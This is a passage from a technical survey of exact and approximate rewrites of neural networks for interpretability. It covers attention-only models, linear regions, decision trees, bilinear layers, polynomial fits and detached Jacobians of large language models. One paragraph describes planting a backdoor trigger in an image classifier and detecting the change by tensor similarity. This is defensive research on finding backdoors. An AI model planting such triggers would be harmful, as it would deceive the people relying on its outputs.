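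The relative difficulty of interpreting MLP and attention layers has also changed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) reported significant progress in breaking MLP computation into interpretable steps, but called the explanation of attention patterns a "major missing piece". Ordinary heads have a problem like that of polysemantic neurons. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described preliminary experiments on an 18-layer transformer, in which they trained a sparse replacement for an attention layer whose features could each use several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked harder to interpret. This suggests that the original model spreads single functions over several heads. Rewriting neurons as heads therefore does not produce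 components that researchers already know how to interpret.

Jermyn and colleagues also added an artificial head that always attends to the current token, so that their replacement could imitate MLPs too. Many of the learned features used only this head. These features resemble Huben and Morris's construction, but they come from training and only approximate the original layer.

### Models trained without MLPs

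In separate work, researchers build attention-only models from scratch. These are new networks with their own weights, so interpreting them does not explain an existing transformer, but it can show what MLPs contribute. Some researchers also use small attention-only models as test objects, such as the two-layer, 3-million-parameter model in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025).

In principle, a transformer doesn't need MLPs. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) proves that two attention layers with linear maps can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded domain. The construction stores evenly spaced output values and uses the softmax to select the nearest one. With 100 values between 0 and 1, the spacing adds an error of at most 0.01. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

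*Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) replaced each MLP with learned key and value vectors that every token can attend to, whatever the text. These "persistent vectors" resemble the bias token, but they compete with one another and with the text in the same softmax. In Huben and Morris's construction, each neuron has its own softmax, and its output does not depend on the other neurons. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, a model with persistent vectors and 114 million parameters matched a standard transformer with 209 million, at 0.98 bits per character. Without the persistent vectors, the architecture performed poorly on a similar test.

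Other models have neither MLPs nor a substitute for them. In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained one with 122 million parameters that predicted the last word of a passage correctly 38% of the time, compared with 40% for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Such models need many more layers to perform as well as standard ones, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

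Depth matters for any fair comparison, because deleting the MLPs also removes most of a model's parameters. Ndubuaku and colleagues therefore compared a 20-layer attention-only model with three standard transformers, training each on 105 billion tokens of mostly reasoning text. The attention-only model had 24.1 million parameters. Its loss, in nats (units of natural logarithm), was higher than that of each standard model:

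| Standard model matched on | Layers | Parameters | Extra loss without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87.1 million | 0.470 |
| Training compute | 9 | 43 million | 0.263 |
| Parameters | 4 | 24.1 million | 0.006 |

At equal parameter count, most of the gap disappeared, although the attention-only model needed about twice as much compute per token. The figure of 0.006 comes from two pairs of training runs. In a third pair, the attention-only model was ahead by 0.049, but the standard model had become unstable near the end of training.

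The remaining disadvantage was mostly in the questions at the start of each document, where the models had little earlier text to use. Ndubuaku and colleagues concluded that MLPs mainly help with knowledge stored in the weights. They predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on educational web pages, which demand more such knowledge, and then measured 0.040. They had first predicted, wrongly, that the gap would be in answers to memorisation exercises. Their models had at most 87 million parameters, so the near-equality may not hold for large language models, which store far more knowledge.

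## Rewriting MLPs as linear regions, decision trees and polynomials

Turning neurons into attention heads leaves every nonlinearity in place. ReLU networks allow a more radical rewrite, because a ReLU neuron either returns its input unchanged or outputs zero. Once we know which neurons are active, the whole network reduces to multiplying the input by one matrix and adding one constant vector.

### The linear map of one region

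Take a network with two hidden layers:

$$f(x) = W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

For a given input, let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Then each ReLU does the same as multiplication by its $D$, and multiplying out gives

$$f(x) = \underbrace{W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1}_{A}\; x \;+\; \underbrace{W_3 D_2 (W_2 D_1 b_1 + b_2) + b_3}_{c}$$

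Every input with the same on/off pattern has the same $A$ and $c$. These inputs form a linear region, and the formula is exact everywhere in it. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that each region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, which may extend to infinity. This is because a first-layer neuron is on when a linear function of $x$ is positive, so fixing its state puts a linear inequality on $x$. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the inputs to the second layer are also linear in $x$, so its neurons add linear inequalities too.

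A small network for the larger of two numbers shows what the resulting table looks like:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Three neurons have eight on/off patterns, but $x_2$ and $-x_2$ can't both be positive. Leaving aside the boundary lines, four regions remain:

| Region | Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 > x_2$ | First, third | $x_2 + (x_1 - x_2) = x_1$ |
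| $x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 < x_2$ | First | $x_2$ |
| $x_2 < 0$ and $x_1 > x_2$ | Second, third | $x_2 + (x_1 - x_2) = x_1$ |
| $x_2 < 0$ and $x_1 < x_2$ | Second | $x_2$ |

The exact table contains only two distinct linear maps, so it is twice as long as it needs to be, even for a network of three neurons. A person would describe the function with the single condition $x_1 > x_2$. The sign of $x_2$ appears in the table only because this network uses a pair of ReLU neurons to carry $x_2$ through unchanged.

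In a transformer, this rewrite covers one ReLU MLP at a time, as a function of that MLP's input. Attention and normalisation are not piecewise linear, although one can freeze both for a single input. GELU and SiLU are curved everywhere, so MLPs that use them have no linear regions.

### OpenBox

Chu and colleagues turned the formula into a method called OpenBox. It runs the network on each training example and records the on/off pattern. If the pattern is new, it computes and stores the region's linear map and inequalities. OpenBox adds a region that contains no training data only when a later input falls in it.

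They tested the method on three small classification tasks. One used synthetic points in the plane, and the other two used 28 × 28 Fashion-MNIST images, with ankle boots against bags in one and coats against pullovers in the other. For each task they trained an ordinary ReLU network and a second one whose weights had to be non-negative and sparse.

| Task | Hidden neurons | Possible patterns | Patterns found, ordinary network | Patterns found, constrained network |
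|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Boots and bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

The comparison method was LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input. On 600 test images per image task, OpenBox's predictions were identical to the network's, while LIME's were close on boots and bags but very different on coats and pullovers. Some of LIME's "probabilities" fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The algebra guarantees OpenBox's exact match, so this part of the test only checked the code.

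Chu and colleagues' consistency result is more informative. They compared the explanation for each image with the one for its nearest neighbour. OpenBox gave identical explanations for about half of the images, because the image and its neighbour lay in the same region. LIME's explanations were less similar throughout. OpenBox's advantage depends on having few regions. In a layer with thousands of neurons, two inputs will rarely activate exactly the same ones, so each input may have its own linear map.

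The constrained networks were almost linear on their training data. For coats and pullovers, one region held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear map classified 89.4% of them correctly. That map is therefore right on at least 88% of all 8,000 images, while logistic regression, which is also linear, reached 84.7%. So most of the network's lead over logistic regression comes from finding a better linear map, not from the "divide and conquer" strategy that Chu and colleagues saw here, in which the network sets a few difficult images aside so that a linear map can separate the rest.

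Exactness did not make the maps readable either. In the ordinary network for coats and pullovers, the weights of the largest region's map looked cluttered when displayed as an image. Only the constrained network, which is a different network, produced a clear image that highlighted collars and shoulders.

### One tree for the whole network

A list of regions doesn't say how to find the right one. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, arranged the on/off tests as a tree:

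1. Test whether the first neuron of the first layer is on, and branch. Do the same for the other neurons in that layer.
2. On each branch, the first layer's pattern is now known, so every second-layer neuron is a known linear function of the original input. Test these neurons in turn.
3. Continue through the layers. At each leaf, store the linear map for that pattern.

The decision tree matches the network exactly on all inputs, which *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves for feedforward ReLU networks. The tree's depth is the number of hidden neurons, so $d$ neurons give up to $2^d$ leaves. A first layer of 64 neurons can already produce $2^{64}$ branches, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

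Many branches are impossible, and one can delete those without changing the function. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5. It used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.3 instead of setting them to zero. The full tree had 16 leaves, of which five remained:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| $x < -1.16$ | $-3.67x - 3.22$ |
| $-1.16$ to $0.11$ | $-1.00x - 0.12$ |
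| $0.11$ to $0.32$ | $2.37x - 0.50$ |
| $0.32$ to $1$ | $0.55x + 0.09$ |
| $x > 1$ | $3.47x - 2.83$ |

This is about as good as exact rewrites get. A reader can easily see that the network never learned that $x^2$ is symmetric. Its output is negative for $x$ between −0.12 and 0.21, although $x^2$ is never negative, and at $x = 10$ it would output 31.9 instead of 100.

The tree is compact because the input is a single number. It has 14 parameters, compared with 13 in the network. For a classifier with two inputs and about the same number of neurons, Aytekin's cleaned tree had 39 parameters, compared with 15 in the network.

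Aytekin's claim that the result covers any activation function and any normalisation needs qualifying. With a smooth activation function, a single neuron gives infinitely many branches, which Aytekin concedes may not be useful. He also assumes that normalisation is a fixed linear operation after training, which is true of batch normalisation but not of LayerNorm or RMSNorm.

### Deep networks made shallow

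Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, turned the list of regions back into a network. However deep the original is, the new one has three hidden layers, and some of its weights are infinite. It works as follows:

1. The first layer passes the input along and has one neuron for each inequality that bounds a region. The neuron's value is the amount by which the input violates the inequality, or zero if it doesn't.
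2. The second layer adds up the violations for each region. The total is zero for the region that contains the input.
3. The third layer computes the linear maps of all regions at once and subtracts infinity times the total violation from each (with $\infty \cdot 0 = 0$). ReLU sets all the results to zero except the right one. A second set of neurons handles negative outputs.

For the input $(3, 1)$, the four linear maps of the network for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ give 3, 1, 3 and 1, in the order of the table of regions above. The total violations are 0, 2, 1 and 3, so only the first result is kept and the output is 3. The weights must be infinite because an input can lie arbitrarily close to a boundary, where the violation is tiny.

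The construction fails on the boundary itself. The input $(3, 0)$ lies between two regions and violates no inequality of either by a positive amount, so the network keeps both results and outputs $3 + 3 = 6$. The theorem states equality for every input, but the construction in its proof gives it only in the interior of each region.

With $n$ inputs, $m$ outputs, $p$ regions and $k$ inequalities, the three layers have $2n + k$, $2n + p$ and $2pm$ neurons. For the maximum of two numbers, each layer has 8 neurons, so a network with three hidden neurons becomes one with 24. Finding the regions is the slowest part, since the search can take time proportional to $2^N$ for $N$ neurons. Networks with five or six neurons in each of the first two layers took about 100 seconds.

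In return, the new network offers a known linear map for each input. Villani and Schoots used it to compute SHAP values, a common measure of how much each input contributed to an output. People usually have to estimate these values, but in a region with linear weights $\alpha$, the value for input $i$ is $\alpha_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average over a chosen set of inputs in the same region.

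The price is that the original's sequence of steps disappears. Suppose one network computes the largest of three numbers as $\max(\max(x_1, x_2), x_3)$ and another as $\max(x_1, \max(x_2, x_3))$. Their outputs agree on every input, so each is a perfect description of what the other computes. Yet only one of them ever computes the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. If we describe the function by its three linear maps, "output $x_1$ if it is the largest" and so on, both networks lead to the same shallow form, and nothing in it reveals which of the two it came from. Villani and Schoots present this as an attraction: concepts that a deep network builds up layer by layer "can be rearranged horizontally". For someone who wants to know how the network reached its answer, it is a loss. (Cross-layer transcoders can lose depth in a similar way.)

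As written, Villani and Schoots's algorithm can map networks with the same function to different shallow networks, although they state that it maps them all to one. For example, swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the formula for the maximum of two numbers gives another network for the same function, but this network has a region boundary at $x_1 = 0$ instead of $x_2 = 0$. The algorithm would first have to merge neighbouring regions that share a linear map, but the construction requires convex regions, and a merged region may not be convex.

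### Bilinear layers

Linear regions multiply because every neuron has a switch. A bilinear layer has no switches. It is a SwiGLU layer without the SiLU, and it came close to SwiGLU in Shazeer's comparison:

$$\mathrm{Bilinear}(n) = W_{\text{out}}\big(W_{\text{gate}}\, n \odot W_{\text{up}}\, n\big)$$

Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) introduced a way to split them into eigenvectors. To see how it works, choose an output direction $u$, such as the unembedding row of one token. Let $g_a$ and $p_a$ be the two sets of input weights of neuron $a$, and $o_a$ its output direction. The layer's output along $u$ is

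$$\sum_a (u \cdot o_a)(g_a \cdot n)(p_a \cdot n) = n^\top B\, n, \qquad B = \sum_a (u \cdot o_a)\, g_a\, p_a^\top$$

This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. Since $n^\top B n = n^\top B^\top n$, one can replace $B$ with its symmetric part $(B + B^\top)/2$. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1, so

$$n^\top B\, n = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (v_i \cdot n)^2$$

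The equality holds for all inputs. Each term depends on a single direction, and there are no cross terms between directions.

The simplest case is a layer that multiplies two numbers. Here $B$ has a single 1 in its upper right corner, and its symmetric part has ½ in both off-diagonal places. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives

$$x_1 x_2 = \frac{(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2}{4}$$

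For $(3, 1)$ the terms are $16/4$ and $-4/4$, which add up to 3. If only one input is present, as in $(1, 0)$, the terms are $1/4$ and $-1/4$, which cancel. A pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign therefore indicates an "and", where the output depends on both inputs being present.

The rewrite removes the neurons, and many different sets of neurons give the same symmetric matrix. But it loses no information about the order of steps, because all the neurons in a layer act in parallel. The eigenvectors depend on $u$, which the reader has to choose.

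### What the eigenvectors show

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied this to image classifiers and small language models they had trained with bilinear layers.

In an image classifier, each class has a natural direction $u$. For a model trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were large. Images of the leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 showed that they responded to its horizontal top stroke and lower curve. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Models from separate training runs had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

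The eigenvector images were clean only for models trained with random noise. Without the noise, the eigenvectors concentrated on a few pixels near the edge. Pearce and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting and tested it by building a mask that altered only edge pixels used in fewer than 1% of images. Adding the mask made the model misclassify digits, so the eigenvectors had revealed a real weakness without any search over inputs.

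They also took up a public challenge to find the hidden rule behind an image classifier's labels. The label depends on an image's similarity to one particular picture of a 1, or to its negative. Their method does not work on the architecture used in the challenge, so they had to train new, bilinear models, in which a single eigenvector showed the picture. They recovered the rule, but did not learn how the original network had implemented it.

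Language models are harder to analyze this way because a middle layer has no obvious output directions. Pearce and colleagues took directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary. The quadratic form for each direction is exact, but the directions come from a learned approximation.

The main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One feature in layer 4 becomes active at words such as "not" and "never" and raises the probability of "good", "safe" and "nice". The interactions behind it look like an "and" of two conditions, because the context has to favour a negative word such as "bad" and the current word has to be a negation. The two dominant eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, close to the pattern for multiplying two numbers. Their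 eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or about 44% of the variance. The prediction is better at large activations, with a correlation of 0.76 when the feature is active.

Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested features more broadly, in this model and two larger ones with up to 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, one eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two eigenvectors reached more than 0.75. How simple a layer appears can depend heavily on how long the autoencoder that extracts its features was trained. In one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

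### The cost of choosing a bilinear model

The quadratic form is an exact rewrite of a bilinear layer, but almost no widely used model has such layers, so using it usually means training a new model, which may perform slightly worse. In story models with about 30 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes. But bilinear layers run faster, and at equal training time the losses were 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU.

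Another option is to convert an existing model. SiLU is the function $u \cdot \sigma(\beta u)$ with $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ the function becomes $u/2$, which is linear, so lowering $\beta$ to zero turns SwiGLU into a bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues did this to the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, lowering $\beta$ over 120 million tokens of training and then training for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than with the same extra training but no conversion. Like GPT-2 without LayerNorm, the converted TinyLlama is a new model whose internals may differ from the original's.

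Attention can also be made polynomial. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that drops the softmax and multiplies two sets of raw attention scores. Each score contributes two input factors and the values contribute one, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), Logan Riggs compared language models with 500 million parameters and found that the polynomial variant needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Because of several caveats, Riggs's estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better.

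### Comparing whole polynomial networks

If every layer is a polynomial, so is the whole network. Its coefficients form a tensor, an array with more than two indices, from which one could in principle read the function. But the tensor grows rapidly with depth because the layers' degrees multiply. Two bilinear layers give degree 4, and twelve give degree 4,096. With 512 inputs, a single output of degree 4 already has $513^4$ coefficients, about 69 billion.

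Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid writing the tensor out. They use a layer-by-layer calculation, which Dooms and colleagues introduced in 2025, to compare two networks $f$ and $g$ directly from their weights:

$$\mathrm{sim}(f, g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x) \cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) \rVert^2 \;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) \rVert^2}}$$

The averages are over normally distributed inputs and can be computed without sampling. The score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

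A test with a backdoor shows the advantage over comparing outputs on ordinary data. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then added a black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelled them all as 9. The model learned to answer 9 to 96% of images with the diamond, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then measured how clearly each score separated the versions saved before the change from those saved after it:

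| Score | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" alone | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Only someone who already knows about the diamond can use the last score. Tensor similarity works without that knowledge, but it requires an earlier version of the model for comparison. It shows that the function changed but does not identify the trigger.

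A score of 1 proves that two networks are functionally equivalent, but the score ignores by design how the weights produce the function. This result is narrower than the claim by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues that the score verifies whether two networks "execute identical internal logic". The two networks that compute the largest of three numbers show why functional equivalence falls short of mechanistic faithfulness. Scores below 1 also need careful interpretation, because they average over random inputs that don't resemble photographs or text.

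This line of research is still small. The largest test so far used a two-layer attention-only model, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, found only three substantive works on interpretability. In one newer branch, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses quadratic features to build dictionaries for other models' activations. These dictionaries are trained, so they are not exact rewrites of the models they describe.

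### Polynomial fits to ordinary MLPs

No polynomial can equal ReLU on all inputs. ReLU is zero for every negative number, and a polynomial with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere. A polynomial can therefore only approximate an ordinary MLP.

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the linear or quadratic function with the smallest average squared error, assuming normally distributed inputs. Despite the title, the resulting polynomial does not compute the same function as the MLP. For an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the matrix of the best linear fit is

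$$W_{\text{out}}\, \bar{D}\, W_{\text{in}}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of the probabilities that each neuron is on. In a linear region, the exact matrix has ones and zeros in those places. The best linear fit is thus the average of all the regions' matrices, weighted by how often inputs fall in each region.

For a single ReLU neuron whose input $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the best linear fit explains 73% of the variance in the output. The best quadratic fit, roughly $0.2 + 0.5u + 0.2u^2$, explains 97%, but it is inaccurate for inputs far from 0. At $u = 10$ it gives about 25 instead of 10, and at $u = -10$ it gives about 15 instead of 0.

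Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on MNIST and found quadratics that explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs. They measured this on artificial inputs drawn from a mixture of normal distributions that matched the ten digits. Since a quadratic explains 97% of the variance in a single ReLU neuron's output on such inputs, the high figure may partly reflect the shape of ReLU rather than anything special about the trained network.

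A test on the original network gives better evidence that the fits pick up something the network uses. The linear fit responds to only ten directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space. Removing four of them from the test images reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to near chance, although people could still read the digits.

Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the linear fit became much worse while the quadratic fit stayed about as good. Belrose and Rigg concluded that the network was learning features that depend on pairs of pixels.

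A quadratic fit has eigenvectors that can be read like those of a bilinear layer, but they describe the fit rather than the network. Computing the fit also takes a lot of computation. MNIST has 307,720 products of pixel pairs, so Belrose and Rigg could not solve the quadratic case exactly for their mixture of inputs. They started from the formula for a simpler distribution and improved the fit by training. They consider degree 2 the practical limit for layers with tens of thousands of activations, and they have not tried the method on a transformer.

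## Turning the whole network into a linear map for one input

For a single input, a whole current language model has an exact linear form, including its softmax attention, normalisation and gated neurons. Linear regions and polynomials don't cover those components, though they describe an MLP on many inputs at once. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, wrote the model's final vector as a sum with one term per input token, where each term is a matrix times that token's embedding.

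### Freezing each nonlinearity

Every nonlinear step in a transformer multiplies something linear by a factor that depends on the input. One can freeze all of these factors at their values from a single run, as Elhage and colleagues did with attention weights. An asterisk marks a stored value:

| Step | Formula | Frozen factor | Part that stays linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $\gamma \odot x / \mathrm{rms}(x)$ | $1/\mathrm{rms}(x^*)$ | $x$ |
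| Attention head | $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, n_j$ | $A_{ij}^*$ | $n_j$ |
| SiLU neuron | $\sigma(u)\, u$ | $\sigma(u^*)$ | $u$ |
| GELU neuron | $P(Z \le u)\, u$ | $P(Z \le u^*)$ | $u$ |
| SwiGLU neuron | $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\, p$ | $\mathrm{SiLU}(g^*)$ | $p$ |

For a ReLU neuron, the frozen factor is 1 or 0 and stays correct throughout a linear region, but the factors in the table change with almost any change to the input.

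With the factors fixed, normalisation at position $j$ is multiplication by a matrix $G_j = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)/\mathrm{rms}(x_j^*)$. An attention layer and a SwiGLU layer then become

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{h*}\, W_{OV}^h\, G_j\, x_j, \qquad x_i' = \Big(I + W_{\text{out}}\, \mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, n_i^*)\big)\, W_{\text{up}}\, G_i'\Big)\, y_i$$

where $G_i'$ is the matrix for the normalisation before the MLP. Both formulas are linear in the stream. Chaining them through all $L$ layers and the final normalisation gives

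$$N(x_i^L) = \sum_{j \le i} J_j^+\, x_j^0$$

with one $d \times d$ matrix $J_j^+$ for each input token. The formula has no constant term because many open-weight models have no biases. In a model with biases, one would have to add a constant vector.

Golden used PyTorch, a neural network library that computes derivatives automatically, instead of multiplying these matrices out. PyTorch's `detach` operation makes it treat a chosen number as a constant when computing derivatives. Golden detached the frozen factors and computed the Jacobian of the final vector with respect to the embeddings. The Jacobian of a linear function is the function's own matrix, so the result, called the detached Jacobian, consists of the matrices $J_j^+$. The model's output doesn't change, because detaching affects only derivatives.

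### The map for "green tea"

The toy model is small enough to do this by hand. With attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a merged matrix whose only nonzero entry is −12, the stream at "tea" after the head is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix} x_{\text{tea}} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -9 \end{pmatrix} x_{\text{green}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

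In the MLP, only the first neuron is on, and the normalisations before and after the MLP both divide by 5. Including these steps gives

$$J_{\text{tea}}^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & -0.32 \\ -0.08 & -0.08 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{green}}^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1.44 \\ 0 & -0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying these matrices by the embeddings $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ gives $(-0.04, -0.16)$ and $(1.44, 0.36)$, which add up to the correct final vector, $(1.4, 0.2)$. Taking the dot product of each result with the unembedding row of "cup" splits the logit of 3 for "cup" into 3.24 from "green" and −0.24 from "tea".

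The ordinary Jacobian, in which the factors also vary, does not reproduce the output. Multiplying it by the two embeddings gives about $(-0.02, 0.11)$ and a logit of 0.08 for "cup". By Euler's theorem, a function's Jacobian at $x$ times $x$ equals $f(x)$ if $f(cx) = c f(x)$ for every positive $c$. ReLU networks without biases have this property. Golden took the idea from Mohan and colleagues, who used it in 2019 to analyse image-denoising networks. Transformers lack the property because of components such as RMSNorm, which cancels any rescaling of its input, so its ordinary Jacobian times $x$ is zero.

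### Low rank and readable directions

Golden computed detached Jacobians for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models. The largest was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The relative error of the reconstruction was about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. The journal version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), used 64-bit arithmetic on models up to Qwen 3 14B and reached errors below $10^{-13}$. Reconstructions from the ordinary Jacobian had large errors in these models too.

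To read the matrices, Golden used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$J = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term measures the input along a direction $v_k$, scales the result by the singular value $s_k$, and writes it along a direction $u_k$. Decoding $u_k$ with the unembedding gives possible next tokens. To decode $v_k$, one can look for the embeddings most similar to it.

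A few terms dominate. Golden measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.02. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

The main example was the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continued with "most". The strongest output directions decoded to "most", "first" and similar words. The input directions decoded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", but also to tokens with no clear link to the prompt.

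Golden also computed the map from the embeddings to the output of each layer. In the early layers the decoded tokens were unintelligible, and words such as "bridge" and "highway" appeared only in later ones. Some of the later token lists are still hard to explain, such as one from layer 29 of Qwen 3 that contains "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Elvis".

For 21 of the 100 phrases, Golden found that the strongest direction in both Llama and Qwen held common, grammatically likely next words. For 38 phrases, Qwen's weaker directions included related words in other languages. For "The broken", these were the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window.

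A pilot experiment used the matrices to change what models write. Golden computed a detached Jacobian up to a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of a different prompt, and mixed the result into that layer. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden took this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning, but the published examples cover only one prompt for each of three models. A simpler explanation may be that the intervention does little more than add a fixed "Golden Gate" direction, because a matrix dominated by one term turns almost any embedding into a multiple of the same vector.

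The full computation took about 10 seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B. An approximate method that finds only the strongest direction for each token handled more than 400 tokens.

### Any output has an exact linear map

The small reconstruction error shows that the code and the algebra are right. It is not evidence that the matrices explain the model, because an exact linear map exists for any function $f$ at any input $x \neq 0$:

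$$J = \frac{f(x)\, x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}, \qquad J x = f(x)\, \frac{x^\top x}{\lVert x \rVert^2} = f(x)$$

Building this matrix requires only the input and the output, so it would work equally well if $f$ were a lookup table. For $k$ input tokens, using the matrix $f(x)\, x_j^\top / (k \lVert x_j \rVert^2)$ for token $j$ gives each token an equal share of the output. In the "green tea" model, this assigns 1.5 of the "cup" logit to each word.

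The low rank is also weak evidence. The matrix above has rank 1, its output direction is the model's output, and its input direction is the input embedding. Decoding these two directions would therefore give the predicted token and the words of the prompt, much like the strongest directions that Golden found. The weaker directions and the maps of single layers are more informative, because the trivial matrix has no counterpart to them.

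The detached Jacobian improves on the trivial matrix because it uses the model's actual attention weights, gates and weight matrices, and also reproduces the output of every layer. These are reasons to think it is faithful to the model's mechanism, provided that freezing keeps the right parts of each step.

### Which factor to freeze

A SwiGLU neuron computes a product, and one can freeze either side of it. Take $\mathrm{SiLU}(x_1)\, x_2$ at the input $(1, 2)$, where the output is $0.731 \times 2 = 1.462$:

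| Frozen factor | Linear map | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Value of the map at $(2, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{SiLU}(x_1)$ | $0.731\, x_2$ | 0 | 1.462 | 1.462 |
| $\sigma(x_1)\, x_2$ | $1.462\, x_1$ | 1.462 | 0 | 2.924 |

Both maps are exact at $(1, 2)$, but each assigns the whole output to a different input. Any weighted average of the two is also exact, so $x_1$ can get any share of the output from 0 to 100%. Golden froze the SiLU side, but the reconstruction error is no reason to prefer that choice.

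At $(2, 2)$ the true output is 3.523, so neither map predicts the effect of raising $x_1$. Removing inputs doesn't settle how to divide the output between them either. Setting either input to zero makes the output zero, so each effect equals the whole output and the two add up to twice the output. A list of contributions that must sum to the output can't represent both effects.

The frozen map also attributes none of the output to queries and keys, as in path expansion with fixed attention patterns. In the toy model, the query from "tea" makes the head attend mostly to "green", but the contribution of −0.24 assigned to "tea" does not include this effect.

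The map can also fail badly for a changed input. Suppose we double the embedding of "green". The first normalisation cancels the change, so the model's logit for "cup" is still 3. The frozen map doubles the contribution of "green" and gives 6.24.

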